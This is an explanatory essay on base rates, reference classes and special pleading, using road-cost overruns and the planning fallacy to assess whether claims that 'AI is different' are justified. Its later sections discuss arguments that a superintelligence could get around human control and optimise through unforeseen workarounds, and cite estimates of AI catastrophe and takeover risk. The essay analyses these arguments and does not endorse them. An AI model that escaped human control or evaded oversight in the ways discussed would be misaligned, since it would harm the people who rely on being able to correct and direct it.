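# Telling justified "this time is different" claims from special pleading

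## Base rates, reference classes and the claim to be an exception

"This time is different" is a novelty claim, meaning a claim that a case differs from similar earlier ones in a way that makes their record a poor guide to it. Investors have made novelty claims about booming markets, planners have made them about their own projects, and many researchers now make one about artificial intelligence. Suspicion is a reasonable first response, since most of what we know about the future comes from similar past cases. But some things really are new, and anyone who dismisses every novelty claim will be wrong about those.

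Telling sound claims from excuses takes a few ideas from statistics and the study of forecasting. The example of a single road can introduce nearly all of them.

### Forecasting a road

Suppose a council wants a new road and its engineers estimate that it will cost £100 million. They have surveyed the route and priced the work, and they don't expect to overrun. How far should the council trust this estimate?

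The council could go through the estimate item by item. Or it could leave the estimate alone and find out what happened to other roads. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, did this for the British government together with the consultancy Cowi. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the record of 172 completed road projects. In 40% of them the overrun came to 10% or less. In the other 60% it was bigger, and one road in five overran by more than 32%. So the council can reason like this:

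- Most roads overrun their budgets by more than 10%.
- This is a road.
- So this road will probably overrun its budget by more than 10%.

Logicians call this a statistical syllogism. It has the form "most F are G; this is an F; so this is probably G." Unlike a valid deductive argument, it can have true premises and a false conclusion, because some roads come in on budget and this may be one of them. Its strength depends on the proportion of F that are G. If 60% of roads overrun by more than 10%, someone who knows nothing else about the council's road should put the chance that it will do so at 60%.

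The 172 roads are the reference class, the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the new one. The 60% is the base rate, or how often the outcome occurred in that class. Any road also belongs to many other classes, such as roads over marshland or roads built by the same contractor, each with its own base rate, so choosing the class can be hard.

The engineers who add up the asphalt and labour take the inside view, which means they forecast from the details of the case. An auditor who starts with the 172 roads takes the outside view and forecasts from the record of similar cases. People also use these terms more loosely. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* lists other senses, such as the contrast between first-person and third-person perspectives, and mentions proposals to drop the terms. Only the narrow forecasting sense matters for novelty claims.

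### Why forecasters start from the record

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) set out the case for the outside view. They described what they called the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after plenty of experience of missing deadlines. Part of the explanation is probability. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes, the weather is good, and so on. Each problem is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can dismiss them all. But if there are ten possible problems, each independent and with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. Adding some slack to the schedule seldom helps enough, because planners stay too close to their first estimate. An auditor who takes the outside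 view and looks up how long such buildings usually take doesn't have to predict which problem will occur.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he assembled a team in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that finished in under seven years. When asked how this team compared with those, he said it was slightly worse. The team carried on anyway, the book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

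Fox knew the record all along, yet his estimate fell in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. Nobody on the team argued that their project was an exception. They just didn't connect the record with their own forecast. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance "surely a fluke" and rests his case on general grounds. A well-chosen reference class puts a forecaster in the right ballpark, and the team's own forecast was nowhere near it.

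One anecdote wouldn't be worth much, but there are measurements too. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Under a third met their own best estimate. The researchers also asked for a date on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half the students met even that one. (The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true gap is wider.)

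The students' forecasts still gave a good indication of who would be slow. Those who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged how slow the group would be as a whole, which is the kind of error a base rate corrects.

Later experiments by Buehler and colleagues help explain why people don't correct this optimism themselves. People blamed their past failures on causes that were external, temporary and specific to the occasion. For example, an academic who didn't get through a briefcase of work last weekend blames the visiting in-laws and expects to finish this weekend because they are away, which is a claim that this time is different. Observers who forecast someone else's completion time made more use of the past and, if anything, overestimated the time needed. When the researchers told people to connect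 their past experience with the present prediction, the optimism disappeared.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) generalised the point, arguing that decision makers in organisations have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. Kahneman and Tversky observed that knowing a project in detail, or being deeply involved in it, can hide the relevance of other projects. The wording of the question also has an effect. Engineers asked what a product will cost to develop start adding up components, but if they are asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget, they are likely to remember other products that did.

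Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within that distribution. If the council can accept a 50% risk of overrunning on its £100 million road, it should add 15% and budget £115 million. To reduce the risk to 20%, it should budget £132 million, and to reduce it to 10%, £145 million. Rail projects need far larger additions, 57% for a 20% risk.

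Better methods have not removed the need for such additions. Flyvbjerg puts the average cost overrun at 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over the 70 years for which there are data. Errors caused by bad data or crude models should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as the models improve, but these errors skew toward overruns and have not shrunk. He blames optimism and deliberate lowballing by promoters who want approval. A forecast based on the record of past projects guards against both because it doesn't depend on the promoter's judgment.

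The other large body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015 an agency of the US intelligence community ran a contest with hundreds of questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year picked out the most accurate 2% as "superforecasters". Tetlock's advice is to begin with the outside view and only then adjust. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes an example from the book *Superforecasting* about whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. A superforecaster first looks up the share of American households that own one, about 62%, and then adjusts that figure up or down using what is known about the family, though it's tempting to start with the family's details.

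Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that a training module of under an hour, which taught the use of base rates among other things, improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that when trained forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. He adds that questions with a good reference class may simply be easier. Together with the planning studies, this evidence makes a strong but not conclusive case for starting from the record.

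That leaves the size of the adjustment. Kahneman and Tversky offered a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, which is 0 for someone who predicts no better than chance and 1 for someone who is always right. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough conversion, 2 × 0.8 − 1, gives 0.6 for ρ, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. A publisher with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every book, however much he likes it. Kahneman and Tversky said at the time that nobody had systematically tested their procedure, but the logic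 is sound, because the less accurate an expert's predictions have been, the closer the forecast should stay to the average.

### Asking to leave the class

Someone who claims novelty is arguing that their case doesn't belong in the reference class. The council's engineers do this if they accept the record for roads but argue that it doesn't apply to theirs. To support the claim, they need an excepting feature, a property that sets this road apart and changes its chance of an overrun, such as an unusually thorough survey of the ground. A difference alone isn't enough, because every road differs from every other in countless ways.

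Professional forecasters tend to be skeptical of claims that a case is unique. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* says that "uniqueness is a matter of degree" and describes superforecasters looking for comparison classes even for the hunt for the fugitive warlord Joseph Kony. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam, similarly says that "unique projects are rare."

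The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim to be an exception. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 60% of the roads that stayed within 10% of budget had a thorough ground survey, compared with 30% of those that didn't. The ratio is 2, so a thorough survey doubles the odds that the council's road will stay within 10%, from 2:3 (a 40% chance) to 4:3 (about 57%). The engineers' confidence has a ratio close to 1, because the engineers whose roads overran were mostly confident too.

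British transport planning has a rule of this kind. Flyvbjerg explains that managers may add less to their budget than the record of similar projects suggests only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people behind those projects. He describes the rule's first test, in 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. Based on the record of rail projects, the addition should have been 57%, making £400 million. The guidance allowed a smaller figure if there was strong evidence of better risk control, but Ove Arup judged the promoter's justification weak. Edinburgh's trams opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. Even the estimate based on other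 rail projects was too low, as Ove Arup had warned was likely at such an early stage of planning.

A fair objection is that a forecaster who always stays near the class average will almost never predict the extraordinary things that do happen. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few true exceptions only by mistaking many ordinary cases for exceptions, which they thought a bad trade in most situations. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and someone guarding against a disaster may gladly accept false alarms. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed that some questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no relevant record, so a forecaster has only the details to go on. Flyvbjerg, too, grants that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

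This matters most for the possibility of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Superforecasters put the chance of one this century far lower than many AI experts do, partly because the two groups disagree about whether the past is a guide. Caplan's post takes the sceptical view. He writes that disasters happen but "almost all specific predictions of major disasters do not come to pass", so he likes to bet against them. A worried expert can agree with that and still reply that AI is an exception because no earlier technology could plan and act for itself, so the failed predictions about other technologies belong to a different reference class.

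The superforecasters' track record is not conclusive, because the tournament questions mostly concerned events less than a year away, and Tetlock's earlier research found that the accuracy of expert predictions declines toward chance about five years out. Kokotajlo concedes that the outside view may not be useful for some questions about advanced AI. But he points out that people wrongly say the same about fast-moving political crises, and he concludes that AI forecasters should use the outside view far more than comes naturally to them.

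## What separates a justified exception from special pleading

The council's engineers argue that the record of other roads shouldn't apply to this one because they surveyed the ground thoroughly. A promoter might argue the same thing because he has a good feeling about the project. Both may be sincere, but only the engineers have given a reason the council can check.

The promoter is guilty of special pleading, which means claiming an exemption from a general rule without a good reason for it. Fallacy Files' *Special Pleading*, an entry on a website about errors in reasoning, gives the form:

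- Xs are generally Ys.
- This is an X.
- This X is an exception because it has feature I (where I is irrelevant).
- So this X is not a Y.

Many restaurants that ban animals make a justified exception for guide dogs, because blind customers might otherwise be unable to eat there. In 2004 the head of a police union in Suffolk County, New York, sought an unjustified exception when he said that officers should extend a "professional courtesy" to other officers and their families instead of ticketing them. An officer chasing a suspect has a reason to break the speed limit, but an off-duty officer driving home has no more reason than anyone else. According to Fallacy Files, people seldom ask for an exemption simply because of who they are, since that would fool nobody. Instead, they point to a real difference between themselves and others that has no bearing on the rule.

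Special pleading was originally a procedure of English common law in which the two parties answered each other under strict rules until they had isolated the point in dispute. Writers now use the term for several things. *Fallacies of Evading the Facts*, a textbook chapter, uses it mainly to mean describing our own conduct kindly and other people's harshly, as in Bertrand Russell's "I am firm; you are stubborn; he is pig-headed."

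*The Fallacy of Special Pleading* (2017), a blog post, questions whether special pleading is a distinct fallacy. It discusses a stock example in which Barbara, a murderer, accepts that all murderers deserve punishment but wants an exemption because she wouldn't like prison. Her reason is irrelevant, and a critic has to show that before the label applies. In other cases, the critic has to show that the speaker contradicted himself or got something wrong. The label adds little to these complaints except a hint of bad motives. That seems right, so anyone who calls a novelty claim special pleading still has to explain what is wrong with it.

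The opposite error is the fallacy of accident, applying a general rule to a case that is a real exception. Philosophy Pages' *Fallacies of Presumption* explains that a general rule can be true and still allow many exceptions. For example, cutting people with knives is generally a crime, but surgeons aren't criminals for operating on patients.

Forecasters can also commit the fallacy of accident, which is ignoring a feature that makes a difference. Suppose a council is building a road that runs mostly through a tunnel. An auditor who treats it like any other road will expect the average overrun for roads, but bridges and tunnels overrun by more on average. The claim that this road is different is correct, and it justifies expecting a larger overrun. Special pleading is the opposite error of counting a feature that makes no difference.

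### The parts of a novelty claim

The engineers' claim has four parts:

- The rule: most roads overrun their budgets by more than 10%.
- The case: this is a road.
- The excepting feature: the engineers drilled test holes along the whole route.
- The reason: roads overrun because builders hit bad ground that nobody budgeted for, and test holes find it in advance.

Most arguments are about the feature and the reason, and people often leave out the reason. Here the reason may be false even though the engineers did drill the test holes. If Flyvbjerg is right that optimism and deliberate lowballing cause most overruns, test holes won't help much.

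Each way a claim can go wrong suggests a test. The first is whether people can check the feature without already accepting the conclusion. Suppose the engineers say that their road is "properly planned", and the only way to check is to see whether it overruns. They have begged the question, which means they have assumed what they were supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, when the dispute is partly about whether it counts as murder. If the road does overrun, the engineers can say that it wasn't properly planned after all. Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" move, after the patriot who hears that a Scot did something shameful and replies that no true Scotsman would.

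The feature must also affect the outcome. Barbara's dislike of prison is real, but it has nothing to do with whether murderers deserve punishment.

The speaker must also grant the same exemption to every other case that has the feature. *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* discusses a couple, Bill and Jill, who come home from work and find that the dog has wrecked the house plants. Bill says that Jill must clean up because he has worked all day, but she has worked all day too. This test is especially useful in forecasting, because the other cases often have known outcomes. If the council finds 20 earlier roads with test holes and 12 of them overran by more than 10%, that is the same 60% as for roads in general, so the holes are no reason to expect a lower chance of overrunning.

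Finally, some possible observation must be able to count against the claim. An ad hoc rescue is an excuse added to save a claim after a prediction has failed, and it can be legitimate if it can be tested. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit in the nineteenth century, Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Other astronomers could look for that planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. An astrologer who responds to a failed forecast from a client's birth date by saying that the stars at the moment of conception matter too has not offered a comparable test.

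In *Here be Dragons*, a dissertation on pseudoscience, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2011) points out that the astrologer's excuse could explain away any failure. It is also one-sided, because the astrologer brings up conception only when the birth date gives the wrong answer. Boudry adds that an ad hoc hypothesis isn't necessarily false, and that one nobody can test today may become testable later. Likewise, a novelty claim that has no limits on its use or is applied one-sidedly may still be true, but the speaker hasn't given anyone a reason to depart from the base rate.

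Suppose a courier's parcels to an island usually take more than a week because they wait for a weekly ferry. The courier says today's parcel will arrive in two days because it is going by plane. This is clearly a justified exception. The plane removes the cause of the delay, and the customer can check the booking. The courier would say the same of any other parcel on the plane, and the claim is wrong if this one hasn't arrived by the weekend.

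Suppose nine of the last ten restaurants at an address closed within three years, and a new owner says his will last because he is passionate about food. His claim fails on every count. No one else can verify his passion, and it doesn't bring in money for rent. The nine owners who failed were presumably passionate too, but he doesn't think their passion should have saved them. If his restaurant also closes, he can explain it away by saying the town wasn't ready for him.

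The hard case is a drug company developing a treatment for a disease after all 12 earlier drugs failed in trials. The company says its drug will work because it attacks a protein that none of the others touched. Other chemists can check that, and a trial can refute the claim, but nobody knows yet whether the protein has anything to do with the disease. The same reason could also have been given for some of the failed drugs. If eight of them attacked one protein and the other four each attacked a protein that was new at the time, then drugs with a new target have failed four times out of four. The company can answer that the evidence for its protein is better than the evidence for those four was, and it may be right. This isn't special pleading, since the company has offered a relevant reason and a test that it could fail. But it isn't much of a reason to expect success until someone shows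 that the protein matters.

### Claims that nothing can count against

A self-sealing claim is framed so that no observation could count against it. In one of Boudry's examples, conspiracy theorists treat evidence for the official story as proof of a good cover-up. In another, some researchers into psychic powers have proposed that inquisitive observers give off a negative force that cancels the powers, so the experiments fail just as they would if the powers did not exist.

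If a claim is self-sealing, every possible observation is as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no evidence can count for or against the claim. Anyone who would count a sign in favour of a claim has to count its absence against it. Suppose a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing if a claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. The chance of not seeing it is 20% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so its absence divides the odds by 4.

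### The charge against "AI is different"

One essay accuses people who worry about AI of making a self-sealing claim. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, a short post on the EA Forum, starts with three arguments that the risk is overstated, and the answer that each one gets:

- People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they can control AI. The answer is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be more powerful and more alien.
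- Humans and chimps don't strictly optimise for anything, so there is no reason to expect it of AI. The answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find things to optimise, and workarounds that nobody can foresee.
- Current AI systems don't improve themselves in a runaway loop. No firm fires its coders to buy more computing power, and the supply of computing power limits progress. The answer is that a system a step above us would get around limits that look binding to us.

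AgentMa's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the premise that AI is different in kind, so that precedents don't carry over.
2. This premise comes from reasoning about the concept of intelligence rather than from observed cases.
3. Philosophical arguments of this sort predict the world badly.
4. The premise is self-sealing, so evidence can't correct it.
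5. So the premise, rather than any fact, explains why well-informed people put the risk anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5, and it needs strong support before anyone relies on it.

The fourth step is central to the essay, and AgentMa describes three moves that shield the argument from objections. In "reference-class escape", the worried person says that superintelligence lies outside any sample of past cases. In "capability-as-universal-solvent", they say that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. In "disanalogy on demand", they describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument needs.

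People do argue like this, and they shouldn't, but some of these moves are worse than others. Leaving a reference class is fine if the speaker names a relevant feature, as the courier did, but not if the only feature named is "superintelligence". Appealing to unlimited capability is worse. If a sceptic says that chip factories take years to build, someone might reply that a clever enough system would find a way. That reply could be used against any obstacle, so it has the same fault as the astrologer's excuse. A better reply would include a method, such as getting more out of existing chips, which engineers could then assess. People can avoid disanalogy on demand by describing the system in advance and sticking to that description.

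AgentMa has a strong case against some arguments for worry, but the other steps are weaker, and it doesn't follow that "AI is different" is self-sealing whoever says it. In a comment on the post, Vivek S accepts that the history of other technologies is a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But Vivek S thinks it would be dubious to conclude that AI won't automate all human-level cognitive labour because electricity, television, the internet and phones didn't, since there is "a much clearer mechanism" for AI to do it. The comment doesn't explain the mechanism, but one candidate is that an AI model can take the place of a person in a conversation, while a telephone only connects two people. This is a reason for treating AI as an exception, and anyone can check it, though it takes more work to establish that past cases lacked such a cause.

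This only covers automation, though. Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual thinking for judging whether AI might disempower humanity, and admits that it's easy to be deeply confused in both directions. Vivek S therefore concedes much of the second step on the question that matters most.

For the third step, AgentMa cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution. They argued intensely over questions such as "the working class" versus "the people", but none anticipated what we now think mattered more for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurial innovation. AgentMa adds that historians, even with full archives, still can't agree on what ended slavery or how much the internet contributed to GDP. If explaining the past is that hard, predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be harder.

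The Russian example is a good warning, but it is one example, and AgentMa doesn't count how often philosophical predictions have failed. The point about archives confuses forecasting a result with working out how much each cause contributed to it, which can be harder. An auditor can predict that a road project will probably overrun without knowing why road projects overrun.

Luci, a self-declared AI agent that commented on the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, replies that if armchair reasoning can't show that AI is different, it can't show that AI is relevantly the same either. Putting AI in a class with coerced populations or past technology panics is also a judgment call. AgentMa would probably have to accept this. Luci adds that wide uncertainty combined with such high stakes is an argument for caution. That may be right, but precautions have downsides, and a 1% risk doesn't justify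 every precaution that a 50% risk would.

The fifth step doesn't follow, because estimates can differ widely when people start from different probabilities, even if evidence can change everyone's mind. Suppose one person starts with a 0.01 probability that AI is dangerous and another starts with 0.5, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The first moves to about 0.09 and the second to about 0.91. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, and they are still far apart.

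### When "nothing ever changes" is the sealed claim

Sceptics can fall into the same trap. A story on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten concerns a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest vulcanologists study the lava and sometimes raise false alarms. Their rivals secretly consult a rock that bears the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The rivals are right in 99.9% of years, so the queen and her successors promote them. After five centuries only the rivals are left, and they advise calm while the ground shakes. Then the volcano erupts and kills everyone. (At those odds the chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is about 39%.)

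An eruption would refute the forecast on the rock, so the forecast isn't self-sealing, but nothing that happens before an eruption can change the rivals' advice. They would say the same thing whether or not the volcano was about to erupt, so their advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the queen learns nothing from it. Alexander also warns that someone who is 99.9% sure may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts agree, without realising that the experts are all using the same rule. Likewise, ten sceptics who reject a warning about AI only because such warnings usually fail have all given the same reason, which should be counted once.

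Sceptics can also define their terms so that no evidence could count against them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, objects that they go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" to "normal". This summary of their view is hostile, but the objection to the inference is sound, because a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. If every gradual change counted as normal, AI would still be a normal technology even if it took over all human work across fifty years.

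It still makes sense to dismiss most strange claims unexamined. *leogao's shortform* points out that refuting flat-earthers in full would be a huge waste of time, and that everybody needs shortcuts for rejecting things out of hand. But important things do sometimes happen, and someone who only ever says "nothing ever happens" will miss all of them. The shortcut is for deciding which claims to look into. Once someone has looked into one, repeating that most such claims are false adds nothing, because the base rate already accounts for that.

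## Which past cases count as similar

The council's auditor compared the new road with 172 completed roads, but he could have chosen a different group. Suppose the road crosses a marsh, and 16 of the 20 marsh roads on record overran by more than 10%. Suppose too that the contractor has built ten roads, and only three of them overran by that much. The chance of a large overrun is then 60% based on the 172 roads, 80% based on the marsh roads and 30% based on the contractor's roads, and none of these figures is a mistake.

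Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined a probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of cases, recognised that a single event belongs to many series and can have a different probability in each. He advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. The ideal class for the council is marsh roads built by this contractor, and there may not be any. Alan Hájek has since argued that rejecting Reichenbach's definition doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who thinks of a probability as a degree of belief, for instance, still needs to know which facts the belief should rest on.

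Sometimes the auditor can combine classes instead of choosing between them. Suppose the odds of a large overrun are 3:2 for all roads, 4:1 for marsh roads and 3:7 for this contractor's roads. Compared with the odds for all roads, a marsh multiplies the odds by 8/3 and this contractor multiplies them by 2/7. The combined odds are 3/2 × 8/3 × 2/7 = 8/7, or a 53% chance. This assumes that the contractor's advantage is as big on marshes as elsewhere. If all ten of his past roads were on dry ground, the auditor can't tell from his record whether it is.

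The choice of reference class moves the forecast for roads between 30% and 80%. It can change the forecast for an event that has never happened by a factor of thousands, and the people choosing the class for such an event often know which answer they want.

### The class of things said to be like nothing else

In October 2005 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at a small institute concerned with advanced AI, argued about this on a mailing list. Yudkowsky had claimed that no past event is similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view of when it will come. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed a class anyway. Collect the cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, then count how many of the events happened and how long they took. People who think novelty claims have a poor record can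 turn this into a statistical syllogism:

- Most events that people predicted while saying that nothing else was like them did not happen.
- This person says that nothing else is like the event they are predicting.
- So it probably won't happen.

The argument is clever because the claim meant to keep the prediction out of every reference class puts it into one. Hanson left the first line to be settled by counting. He also wanted to record other characteristics of each prediction and use a regression to estimate how much each one matters.

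Yudkowsky (2005), in a message under the same title, rejected the whole idea. In Kahneman's story about the textbook, everyone could see which class was relevant, and Fox could report what had happened to other curriculum teams. Hanson had made up his class after the question came up, with a good idea of what he would find in it. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of cases to look up, so somebody would have to decide which predictions counted, and would probably remember successes or failures according to the conclusion they hoped for.

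Hanson replied the same day that Yudkowsky was being too restrictive, since Kahneman and Lovallo had warned that people treat their problems as unique even when they have useful information about similar ones. He wrote that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, much as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgment. He granted that people may bias the result if they leave out cases because they know how doing so would change it.

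Hanson is right about crude methods when there are past outcomes to learn from. But the formulas that beat experts were fitted to data, and neither man had any data on novelty claims. Without a count of how often such claims have failed, the first premise of the syllogism is only an impression. The best-documented novelty claims are about financial markets. Most of those have failed, but investors may fail for reasons that don't apply to engineers.

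The class is also very mixed. It contains prophecies of the end of the world, perpetual motion machines and the atomic bomb. Suppose someone did collect 1,000 such predictions, and only 100 included a mechanism that anyone could check. If 30% of those 100 came true, along with 1% of the other 900, the overall rate would be 3.9%. Anyone who applied that figure to a prediction with a checkable mechanism would commit the fallacy of accident and underestimate its chance of coming true by a factor of nearly eight. Hanson's regression would deal with this, but only after someone has collected the cases.

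Collecting past novelty claims fairly would be hard, because the successful ones stop looking novel. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy, something no one had ever seen. Because we now think of this as physics, someone compiling a list of wild predictions might not think to include it. Many failures are missing too, since nobody keeps most of the pamphlets that announced a new age. A count from memory could therefore overstate or understate how often such claims turn out to be right.

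An even simpler way to get the answer "never" is to define the class by the property that makes a technology new. *Meta question here*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that this can give a success rate of about 0% for any technology still in development. In 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew, no powered aeroplane had carried a person in controlled flight, so a sceptic who used powered aeroplanes as the class would have put the brothers' chances at zero. The comment defends cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and proposes broader classes, such as technologies that people hoped would prolong life or preserve things they wanted.

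### Reference class tennis

In 2010, a LessWrong user called taw revived the argument in a post titled "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable". Taw wanted to dismiss belief in the Singularity, a runaway improvement in AI, because it belongs to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%.

Hanson put AI in a class with four earlier jumps in growth. In his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, then the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Continuing the pattern, he expected the next jump to bring a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied that other people could choose other classes. He said that if he had to argue this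 way, he would class AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

So taw expected nothing to happen, Hanson expected an enormous economic boom, and Yudkowsky's class suggested something bigger still. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say that it resembled their class, but that doesn't help anyone choose a class beforehand.

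Yudkowsky also asked why anyone trusts the outside view. In one experiment, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People asked only for a date said four days before, and both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually had in the past. In these experiments the past cases resemble each other and the new one, so a forecaster can treat the new case as one more of the same kind. Yudkowsky's test is that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. The council's road passes, but AI fails if the past cases are brains, hunters, farmers and factories. Experiments on essays and shopping are no reason to ignore arguments about how AI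 works, and he preferred to use those arguments to make weak and vague predictions.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, including Yudkowsky's favourites, "intelligence" and "self-improving", and he wanted to know how well those concepts had worked when other people used them to make predictions. That is a fair demand, because a forecaster who gives up reference classes for causal reasoning can still be judged on their track record, or on the lack of one.

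Yudkowsky's test describes the best cases well, but it is too strict as a condition for using a comparison class at all. For example, no country had ever left the euro, and Tetlock suggested treating a possible Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Forecasters in his tournaments constantly had to choose among classes like these, and those who used comparison classes did better, so having several to choose from doesn't make them useless. But nobody has tested long-range forecasts about AI in the same way.

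### Whether to drop the phrase "outside view"

In 2019 Kokotajlo urged AI forecasters to use the outside view far more, but he later decided that the phrase was doing more harm than good. Someone had told him that people must rely on the outside view to understand a rapid rise of AI past human ability, because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view works much better when there are plenty of earlier cases.

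In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo lists what people had come to mean by "outside view". Besides reference classes, it covered continuing a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears both on this list and on his list of things that people call the inside view. He roughly estimates that only about 20% of uses involved reference classes at all. He worries that people give the other methods the trust that reference classes earned in experiments. For example, a forecaster who suspects that her community is too excited about AI might add ten years to her estimate of when it will arrive and call this the outside view, though the ten years came from intuition. Kokotajlo wants people to say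 "reference class", "analogy", "trend" or "wild guess" instead. He uses "analogy" to mean something like a reference class with lower standards, which allows fewer cases and weaker similarities.

Defenders of the phrase replied that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that most of the methods are alike in forecasting without a causal model of the event. They also thought that people neglect such methods more often than they overuse them. One gave the example of an argument from the late 2010s that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI might arrive once computers matched the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both written decades earlier, when computers were far weaker, that AI was at about the level of an insect. (Bostrom may have been joking.)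 These two cases are a tiny class and not much like the experiments on essays, but they are still a reason to distrust the impression that AI had only just reached that level.

The defenders are right that loose comparisons can be useful. But Kokotajlo's advice takes no effort to follow, and a forecaster who has to say "I'm using an analogy" instead of "I'm taking the outside view" invites the listener to ask how good the analogy is.

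### Putting numbers on human extinction

The researcher Zach Freitas-Groff tried to do the job properly for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many classes into which superhuman AI might fall and worked out a frequency for each. These are his figures for the risk over 50 years:

| Class | What he estimated | Lowest to highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
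|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.06% |
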